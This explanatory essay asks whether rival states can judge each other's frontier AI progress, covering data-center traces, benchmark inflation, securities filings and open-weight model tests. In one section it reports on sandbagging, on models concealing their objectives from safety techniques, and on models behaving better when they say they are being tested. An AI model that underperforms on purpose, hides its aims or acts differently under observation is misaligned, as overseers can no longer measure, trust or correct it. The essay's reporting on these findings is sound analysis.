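# The case that AI development is unusually observable

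## What is claimed when AI is called opaque, or observable?

Governments that see artificial intelligence as a source of military power want to know how far their rivals have got with it. The usual example is the United States and China. Companies in both countries build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and each government must judge the other's progress from whatever evidence it can get, such as company announcements, research papers, chip sales, satellite photographs and spies' reports. Writers on security disagree about how good that evidence is. The opacity thesis is that a state cannot judge a rival's AI as well as it could judge weapons it can count, such as ships and missiles. The observability thesis is that AI development leaves enough reliable traces for a rival to judge it well.

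Both sides use a few technical terms. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do that many. Chips differ in speed, so analysts state computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100e. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the finished parameters, so that anyone can download, run and test the model.

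### Why it matters whether a rival can be seen

The worry about opacity comes from an older theory. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that because no authority stands above states, the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, and Germany had colonies and trade to lose. When Germany built its own fleet before the First World War, Britain saw an offensive weapon aimed at it. Jervis thought the British were right that the German fleet was directed against them, but that they overlooked the threat their own ships posed. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) recalls Jervis's term "spiral model" for how states that seek only security can still drive each other into competition.

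Doubt about a rival's strength feeds the spiral. States that can survive being cheated or surprised have what Jervis calls a "margin of time and error", so they need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the country had this margin even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Jervis says inspection helps because it relieves immediate worries and warns of later dangers. Without it, leaders who do not understand the dilemma tend to "play it safe" by arming more. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later.

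How good a state's information about its rival must be depends on the stakes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) models a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) as a trust dilemma, a game in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In its illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is the better choice whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so on these numbers even very poor information can be enough. If the 0 is replaced with −50, to represent being at the mercy of a superintelligent rival, restraint is better only when p is above roughly 86%, and good evidence about the rival becomes very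 valuable. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the race is extremely dangerous, and a lower payoff for mutual racing would reduce the threshold.

### The case for opacity

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to doubt that states can follow each other's AI progress. It criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) under which states deter each other from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. Such a threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing. The commentary warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence, which could start a conflict if sabotage is the policy. They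 might also miss a powerful new model design altogether, which could cause the United States to lose a conflict.

AI Frontiers objects that compute, chips and data centers may be the wrong proxies for AI progress, though it agrees that states should track them closely and does not deny that satellites can see data centers. Progress can also come from new algorithms, new architectures or ways of learning more from less data. Analysts call these gains algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. The commentary's example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending considerably less, and using much less infrastructure, than American developers needed for frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. This objection is the most damaging of the four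 because an analyst could have counted DeepSeek's chips correctly and still underrated its models.

A second problem is speed. If a laboratory makes a breakthrough and progress then accelerates sharply, a rival may not understand what is happening until it is too late to act. The commentary cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days. A government that suspects such a breakthrough must either wait for better information or attack without it, and each side knows that the other faces the same choice. This objection depends on how fast a takeoff would be, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

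There are also many places to watch. The AI Frontiers commentary counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, each decentralized to some degree, and several more in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. It describes security at Western laboratories as lax, and Chinese companies as harder to infiltrate and closely tied to their government. But it concedes that leading Chinese firms increasingly release open models, which foreigners can examine directly.

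The last objection is that espionage is risky. Spying to monitor a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal it, and a botched mission can set off a crisis. Secrecy would also come with disinformation, because a state that fears sabotage has a motive to look weaker than it is, whereas companies are expected to boast. Still, most of this objection concerns the risks of gathering evidence by stealth, through intercepted messages or recruited insiders. It hardly applies to published papers or commercial satellite photographs.

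### The case for observability

Writers who think AI is easy to observe tend to say so in passing, while arguing for something else. Katzke and Futerman, for example, argue that a race to superintelligence risks war between great powers. They say a state could avoid that risk only if its rivals had not grasped what superintelligence means, if it could keep its project secret, or if its rivals expected to win. They call secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required", because a rival could monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activity, and because developers struggle to protect even a model's weights from state hackers. Katzke and Futerman also expect that national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that a state can use without its rival's cooperation, would easily detect the construction of a massive data center. They add in a footnote, however,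 that control becomes harder if developers learn to spread training over many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduce the compute they need.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the same idea when they argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They picture a desert compound full of chips and researchers, "easily observed by satellite" and open to attack. In the same passage they reject a treaty to halt development, because without means of verification each side would fear the other's secret work. The two claims look inconsistent. They fit together only if a satellite can show that a large site exists without showing what goes on inside it. Their later reply to critics is careful on this point. Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, yet they accept that poor visibility raises the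 odds of conflict. They deny only that this is a special fault of their proposal, since it would trouble any race to superintelligence. (Hendrycks is also editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published the original criticism.)

Epoch AI calls the Manhattan Project analogy "somewhat inapt" because a data center buildout is substantially harder to keep secret. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, will cost $32 billion in construction and computing equipment, and will need about as much electricity as Seattle. It had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and vetting that many people from several organizations is hard. Its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The Manhattan Project is also a weak standard of secrecy because key information from it reached the Soviet Union, as Katzke and Futerman point out.

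None of these writers sets out the whole argument for observability. In full, it needs five premises:

1. Frontier AI takes large inputs: chips, electricity, buildings, money and skilled people.
2. These inputs leave traces that are hard to fake.
3. Developers have their own reasons to publish, such as attracting customers, investors and staff.
4. The traces and the publications together predict what a rival's models can do.
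5. All this is better evidence than states had about older weapons.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test. For now, AI development still appears to need large inputs. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. It guessed that companies would continue to train mainly at single sites for the next two years, but called this far from clear. If training were spread across more sites, each would leave a smaller trace. The evidence on traces is already partial. Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centers covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database favors large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the gap does not mean that owners are hiding the rest.

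The argument depends most on inferring capability from traces, and the DeepSeek example challenges that inference. The comparison with older weapons is a different sort of claim, because AI could be hard to judge and still be easier to judge than a submarine fleet or a missile force was.

### What an observer wants to know, and what to trust

Calling AI development "observable" also leaves open what can be observed about it. A government may want to know whether a project exists, how large it is, what its models can do, what the owner uses them for, and what will come next. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

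The physical traces help most with establishing existence and size. Rows of chillers show that a site is a large data center, and an analyst can estimate its computing capacity in H100e from its power and cooling. The traces are less helpful for judging capability, because two developers with equal hardware can produce models of very different quality. To learn what a model can do, someone has to test it, usually on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models.

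How AI is used is even harder to observe. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, distinguishes a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems built on it and the way an institution deploys them, and finds civilian and military purposes mixed in all four. The same compute can run climate models or simulations for military planning. A model that helps with medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage. Hickey considers compute the most promising input for telling the two purposes apart, but grants that this is difficult so early in development. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's admission that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave analysts "in the dark about who uses it".

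How much warning a rival gets of the next advance depends on whether the change is in hardware or in method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power capacity, so a rival who watches the construction gets at least months of warning. A new training method requires no construction and may give no warning.

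Developers can also deceive observers. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act meant to influence what others believe, such as a company's announcement of a giant new data center, and honest and dishonest senders can both produce it. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), explains that signals are easy to send, whereas indices are hard to fake, because faking them would take too many resources or because they are inherent to the actor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on company publications alone and recommends satellite images as an independent check. The chillers in those images are an index, because without them billions of dollars' worth of equipment would overheat. But chillers are physically tied only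 to heat, and therefore to computing capacity, so they are not evidence of the quality of the model inside.

Some evidence is both a signal and an index. A company that releases open weights chooses what to release and when, and may do it to impress, so the release is a signal. But anyone can then test the model, and its performance is an index of the developer's capability. That performance sets only a minimum, since the developer may be withholding a stronger model. When a company reports a benchmark score for a model that outsiders cannot use at all, outsiders cannot establish even that minimum and must take the company's word.

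## Do companies' benchmark scores and public claims show what their models can do?

AI companies publish far more about their products than a weapons laboratory would. When they release a model, they usually post a table of its benchmark scores next to those of competing models, and a foreign intelligence service can read that table as easily as a customer can. How much the service learns from the table depends on why companies publish the scores and how they produce them.

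### Why companies advertise

An AI developer has to persuade customers, investors and researchers, who could all go elsewhere. Customers and investors compare models before they choose. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyzes companies for investors, cited Anthropic's lead on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro when it scored the company before its stock offering. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI told its investors that growth had accelerated after it launched its GPT-5.6 models. Good researchers tend to want to work on the best models, and first place on a well-known leaderboard brings a developer prestige with all three groups.

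A secret weapons program has little reason to publicize what it can do. Its customer is the government, whose officials can read the classified test results. It recruits people with security clearances and loses no sales by keeping quiet. Publishing a radar's exact range would mostly help an enemy plan around it. Governments do show off weapons to deter each other, but they can do so with a parade or a test launch while keeping the specifications secret.

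The commercial motive therefore supports the case that AI development is unusually observable, but only while developers want to sell their models. A government that took over a laboratory, or bought its whole output, could quickly stop the publication of scores. A more immediate problem is that a company gains just as much from a high score when it is inflated, so its motive for publishing scores is also a reason to doubt them.

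### How a developer produces a score

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 problems starts from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the report and the code from before anyone fixed it, and has to write a change. Software then runs tests that the model has not seen, to check that the change solves the problem and has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

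A developer makes several choices when it reports benchmark scores. It chooses which benchmarks to report, and can leave out one on which its model did badly. It chooses which rival models to include and at what settings, so an older rival, or one run at weaker settings, can make the new model look better. It also sets the reasoning effort, which is how much computing the model may use on a problem before it answers.

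A language model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so developers connect it to a "scaffold", a program that does these things and returns the results. A better scaffold can also raise the score of an unchanged model. The independent tests in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* use a scaffold that the group significantly upgraded in February 2026. They cover only 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems, because Epoch AI could not validate the other 16 on its own systems. Leaving out those 16 can change a model's score by two or three percentage points, so a gap of that size between Epoch AI's score and a company's is not evidence of cheating.

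The number of attempts can make a much larger difference. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on any one try, and its tries are independent. Its score on a single try (pass@1) is 60%. If the developer gives credit when at least one of four tries succeeds (pass@4), the score becomes 1 − 0.4^4, or about 97%. If all four must succeed, the score is 0.6^4, or about 13%. All three figures accurately describe the same model. Real models solve some problems every time and others never, which brings the three numbers closer together.

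An analyst can adjust for most of these choices if the company discloses them. Adjusting is harder when the company has withheld results or the test answers were in the model's training data.

### How scores have been inflated

Developers have inflated their scores in both of these ways. The best-documented case of hidden results concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the gap in their strength. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a lead of 100 points.

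*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten in the same period. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing this, and suspect that only certain providers knew they could.

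Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so some are too high by luck, and the developer publishes the highest. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high, equivalent to winning 53% of contests instead of 50%. That is enough to change a ranking but not to make a weak model look like a leading one.

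In practice the versions differ, and the gain can be larger. Two variants of a bigger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Part of such a gap may be real, since the company has picked a version that voters do prefer. The overall gain is unclear from the simulations. The paper puts it at roughly 100 points for ten variants in one place and roughly 50 points for 20 variants in another.

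More worryingly, training on Arena data seems to raise a model's scores on similar questions without improving its general ability much. Companies whose models appear often on the site collect many of its users' questions, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Singh and colleagues trained a model with no Arena data and then with 70% Arena data, using the same total amount of training. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A rival that read the leaderboard as a measure of general progress would have wrongly inferred a large advance. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed the site was showing its models too rarely. They disclose this, and other developers could repeat the test with identical copies.

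When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena rank for a version tuned for conversation but released a different version to the public. When the site's operators ranked the released version, it placed far lower. People noticed the discrepancy within days because anyone could download the released model and compare.

Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment to find out how much of the benchmark OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. Another model, GPT-5, questioned them over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or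 of the human programmers' fixes. Gemini reproduced one fix when given only the problem's identification number.

The same investigation also found errors that made scores too low. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. In some, the tests required a specific function name that the problem didn't mention, so a correct solution using another name would fail. In others, the tests checked for features the problem didn't specify. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best published score by then was 80.9%.

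GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

So the flaws lowered scores on this benchmark while contamination raised them, and an outsider could not tell how far the two canceled out. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected a model's exposure to the test in training, so it stopped reporting its scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI competes with two of the companies whose models it examined, but it reported the same fault in its own, so the rivalry is not a reason for caution here. Its method shows that the models had seen some answers, but does not measure how many points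 each gained as a result.

Even a clean test with sound grading can give the wrong impression of how a model will perform in use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it could do every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

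Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates overstate how often models fail on ordinary requests. The difference between occasional and consistent success is still informative. An army that wants a model to read thousands of aerial photographs a day would care about the lower figure, for consistent success. Such visual perception tasks produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. All the researchers work for Google, but they did not design the exam to flatter their employer. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a competitor's model came first.

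The single-try results also illustrate saturation, the point at which leading models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. Saturation makes the country that is behind in a race look closer than it is, because two models that both get 97% on an old test may perform very differently on harder work. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but each new test has its own scale, so an observer can't continue the series of scores it was using to track a rival's progress from year to year.

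### Scores that are too low

Companies can also understate what their models can do. A developer might keep a stronger model private, publish results from a setting that uses little compute, or train the public version to refuse certain tasks, so that testers can't see how well it could do them. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". A developer can train a model to sandbag, and a model might also do it without its developer's knowledge.

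A model might plausibly hide a skill from its testers. Anthropic has told prospective investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviors, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). That warning concerns a model's aims more than its skills, but a model that can hide its aims from a tester could presumably hide a skill as well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a related difficulty in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When it replayed a scenario in which a model had attacked a software project, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior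 may partly be a response to the test.

Exaggerated claims about a model are easier to catch than understated ones, at least when outsiders can use the model. If a company claims that its model solves 80% of a set of problems, a skeptic can run the model on them and count the correct answers. If the company says that its model cannot design a cyberattack, the skeptic has to get the model to design one. A single success disproves the claim, but failures, however many, could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester used poor instructions or a weak scaffold, or that the model is failing on purpose. Success is harder to fake, because a model that lacks an ability can pass a test of it only if it has seen the answers or found a way to cheat.

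People also have more reason to look for inflated scores and claims than for understated ones. Customers who paid for an overrated model will complain, and competitors are happy to publish a rival's poor results, but hardly anyone complains that a product is better than its maker said.

The market discourages understatement to some extent, since a company that hides its model's skill at programming or law loses sales. Companies are therefore most likely to understate skills that earn little or bring trouble with regulators, such as breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens. This weakens the case for observability, because a rival's military planners would care a great deal about those skills. The direction of the error also matters in a race, since an inflated score may frighten a rival into speeding up, while an understated one may leave it calm until the model's real abilities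 surprise it.

### Who checks the claims

Defenders of the observability thesis can reply that outsiders can soon check a company's claims for themselves. Businesses try out models on their own work before they pay for them on a large scale, and research groups rerun the published benchmarks. Epoch AI reruns SWE-bench Verified and also checks the benchmark itself, which it now labels "Flawed" on its website.

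Some outside tests are also much harder to game than a set of coding puzzles. Mazeika and colleagues built the *Remote Labor Index* (2025) from real paid freelance projects. It measures how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when they introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A model can hardly complete a whole project from memory, and the result is some evidence of its ability to do useful work. But the later figure comes from a product announcement, so a cautious observer would want others to replicate it.

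Testers can keep their questions secret to prevent contamination, but readers then have to trust the tester instead of the developer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, meaning organizations that hide some or all of their testing process. Kelly and colleagues compromise by publishing about a fifth of their prompts and keeping the rest secret.

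The larger limitation is access. An independent group can pay to use any model on sale, but only with the developer's safeguards in place, and it needs the developer's permission to see more. When the UK AI Security Institute ran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked the software project, the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, received material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. In its October 2026 review, METR said its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But the withheld examples led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

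In that case the public record was more flattering than the full one, and only a tester with special access could tell. American and British evaluators get such access because the companies cooperate with them. A Chinese agency assessing Anthropic could not expect the same, nor could an American agency assessing a Chinese company. A rival government can find out roughly what a paying customer can. Within days of a release, it can establish the least the developer is able to do, but not the most.

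### Do legal penalties make claims more reliable?

Companies also make statements for which the law can punish them, and these might be more trustworthy than a table in an announcement. An episode from the autumn of 2026 shows how far off an informal figure can be. The figure was annualized revenue, which companies calculate by projecting recent sales over a year. Investors follow it as the clearest signal of demand at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. A foreign government might follow it too, since customers' spending suggests how useful they find a model.

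In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. On October 8, it emerged that the figure was about $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traced the difference to accounting. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic's method allows it to record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Because investors wanted to compare the two companies, someone had "grossed up" OpenAI's number to match Anthropic's method, and the result then circulated without that explanation.

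Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and nothing in this account suggests that anyone invented a sale. Still, the reaction was strong enough that Wheatley (2026) headlined a report *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. A careful reader could have avoided the mistake, because on September 3 Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) had described the difference in accounting and put OpenAI on track for more than $40 billion. The error lasted only a few weeks, because OpenAI's backers held documents with the lower figure and the *Financial Times* obtained them. As with benchmark scores, an inflated number came to light quickly because people had money at stake.

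On October 26, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed to sell stock to the public. American law requires a company to publish a registration statement before such a sale. Buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in it, and a willful falsehood is a crime, but these penalties come only after somebody discovers the problem. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulatory body has ruled on the document's accuracy, and that telling anyone otherwise is a criminal offense.

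The filing discloses several facts that Anthropic would otherwise have had little reason to publish together. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the expense for the first half of 2026, when the company had revenue of $16.286 billion. An analyst can use that expense to estimate roughly how much computing capacity Anthropic had. If all of it had gone on renting capacity at $2 an hour per H100e, it would have paid for about a million H100e running around the clock for six months. At $3 an hour, it would have paid for fewer than 700,000. The estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because the prices are assumptions and some of the money went on other things. It also does not separate the capacity that trained new models from the capacity that served customers.

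Statements about capability in such a filing are less exact. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), the company's AI, Claude, now writes 90% of its own code. This is good evidence that the model is very useful to professional programmers, because the company would take a legal risk by making it up. But unlike a score on a defined task, a share of code doesn't show how difficult the work was or how much of the design came from engineers. Securities rules require a company to publish accounts and a list of risks, but not its models' test results.

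The list of risks also needs careful reading because a company protects itself from lawsuits by mentioning everything that might go wrong. Nolan counted about 94 pages of business risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages, and including a risk is weak evidence that the company thinks it is probable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees the opposite bias, arguing that Anthropic considerably plays down the danger of its technology to sound like a normal company. He also reads the filing as describing a business plan built on AI that improves AI, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A foreign government would probably find that plan more interesting than any benchmark score.

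A company also has some discretion over timing. The first version of the filing did not include third-quarter results, and some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding them because growth had slowed. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, since the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and expected the figures in a later amendment. Fortune reported the results from a securities filing of November 2, one week after the original, and by the middle of the month Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The obligation to keep updating the document makes it hard for a company to withhold bad financial news for long.

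Some Chinese developers have taken on similar duties. Zhipu and MiniMax published prospectuses before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Hong Kong law also imposes civil and criminal liability for untrue statements in a prospectus. American analysts can use these documents to study the companies' revenue and research spending. But companies publish prospectuses when they want to raise money from the public, and some never need to do so. DeepSeek belonged to a private investment firm and had no prospectus when its R1 model surprised officials in Washington.

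Securities law protects people who buy stock, so it mostly deters companies from exaggerating. Unusually, two American state laws also penalize a developer for making its models seem safer than they are. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026.

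If a company knew its model could help someone build a biological weapon but told the public it could not, SB 53 would give California grounds to act. Customers and competitors are unlikely to expose that kind of understatement. But the fines are small. The maximum fine for a first violation of the New York law is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and the redacted passages are probably the ones a rival government would most like to read.

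## What do published papers and downloadable models reveal?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose which tests others run on it. The strongest downloadable models come from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), and American analysts can examine them on their own computers. But a downloadable model may come without its training data and code, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models released with both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

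### What an analyst can measure

A downloadable model's files show its size and architecture. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses an estimated 50 to 100 billion of them for each token, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group.

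An analyst can use these two numbers to estimate what the model costs to run. If each parameter takes up one byte, K3 fills 2.8 terabytes, and loading it takes at least 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 100 to 200 billion operations for K3. A military planner could use such figures to estimate how many copies a given data center could run. The price a company charges is a weaker guide to running costs, since the company can sell below cost.

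The weights also let a government keep its tests secret. To test a closed model, an agency normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could recognize them or save them for training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, avoided this in April 2026 when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI ran the model on cloud chips it chose and included an unpublished programming test of its own. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check its setup.

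Testers with a model's weights can do more than an ordinary customer, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They can also publish what they find without the developer's permission. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

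### What the files leave out

The files contain little direct evidence of how the developer made the model. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6ND operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The files give N but not D. If K3 has 75 billion active parameters, training it on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 7 × 10^24 operations, and 40 trillion tokens would have taken about 2 × 10^25. An analyst needs a token count from Moonshot or another source to choose between these estimates.

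The weights also come from the training run that worked. They don't show how many runs failed, what the developer spent on staff and chips, or what it will release next. The next release can matter a lot, as Moonshot's models show. In July 2026, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had much more training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. The two tests differ, but anyone still relying on the July assessment in October would have badly underrated Moonshot.

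Even a test of the new model would have underestimated what Moonshot could build, because the company had removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released model failed twice as often. Outsiders know this only because Moonshot announced it. A developer that wanted to look weaker could make the same cuts and say nothing. Foreign analysts could train the downloaded model on hacking material to see how much of the skill comes back, but this would show only the minimum the developer could achieve.

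### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since 2023, American companies have built every model that set a new high on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, so analysts usually ask how many months China is behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar comparison for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The gap between open and closed models is roughly the same as the gap between China and the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

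| Source | Date | Comparison | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Open and closed | General index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed | General index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Chinese and American | 16 benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
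| Goujon and colleagues | August 2026 | Chinese and American | Epoch AI's general index since 2023 | 3–14 months |

Some of the spread comes from when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model had not changed. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. Lambert judged in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Kimi K3 alone had cut the gap from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

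Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity than in general ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They advise caution because some models' scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may since have narrowed.

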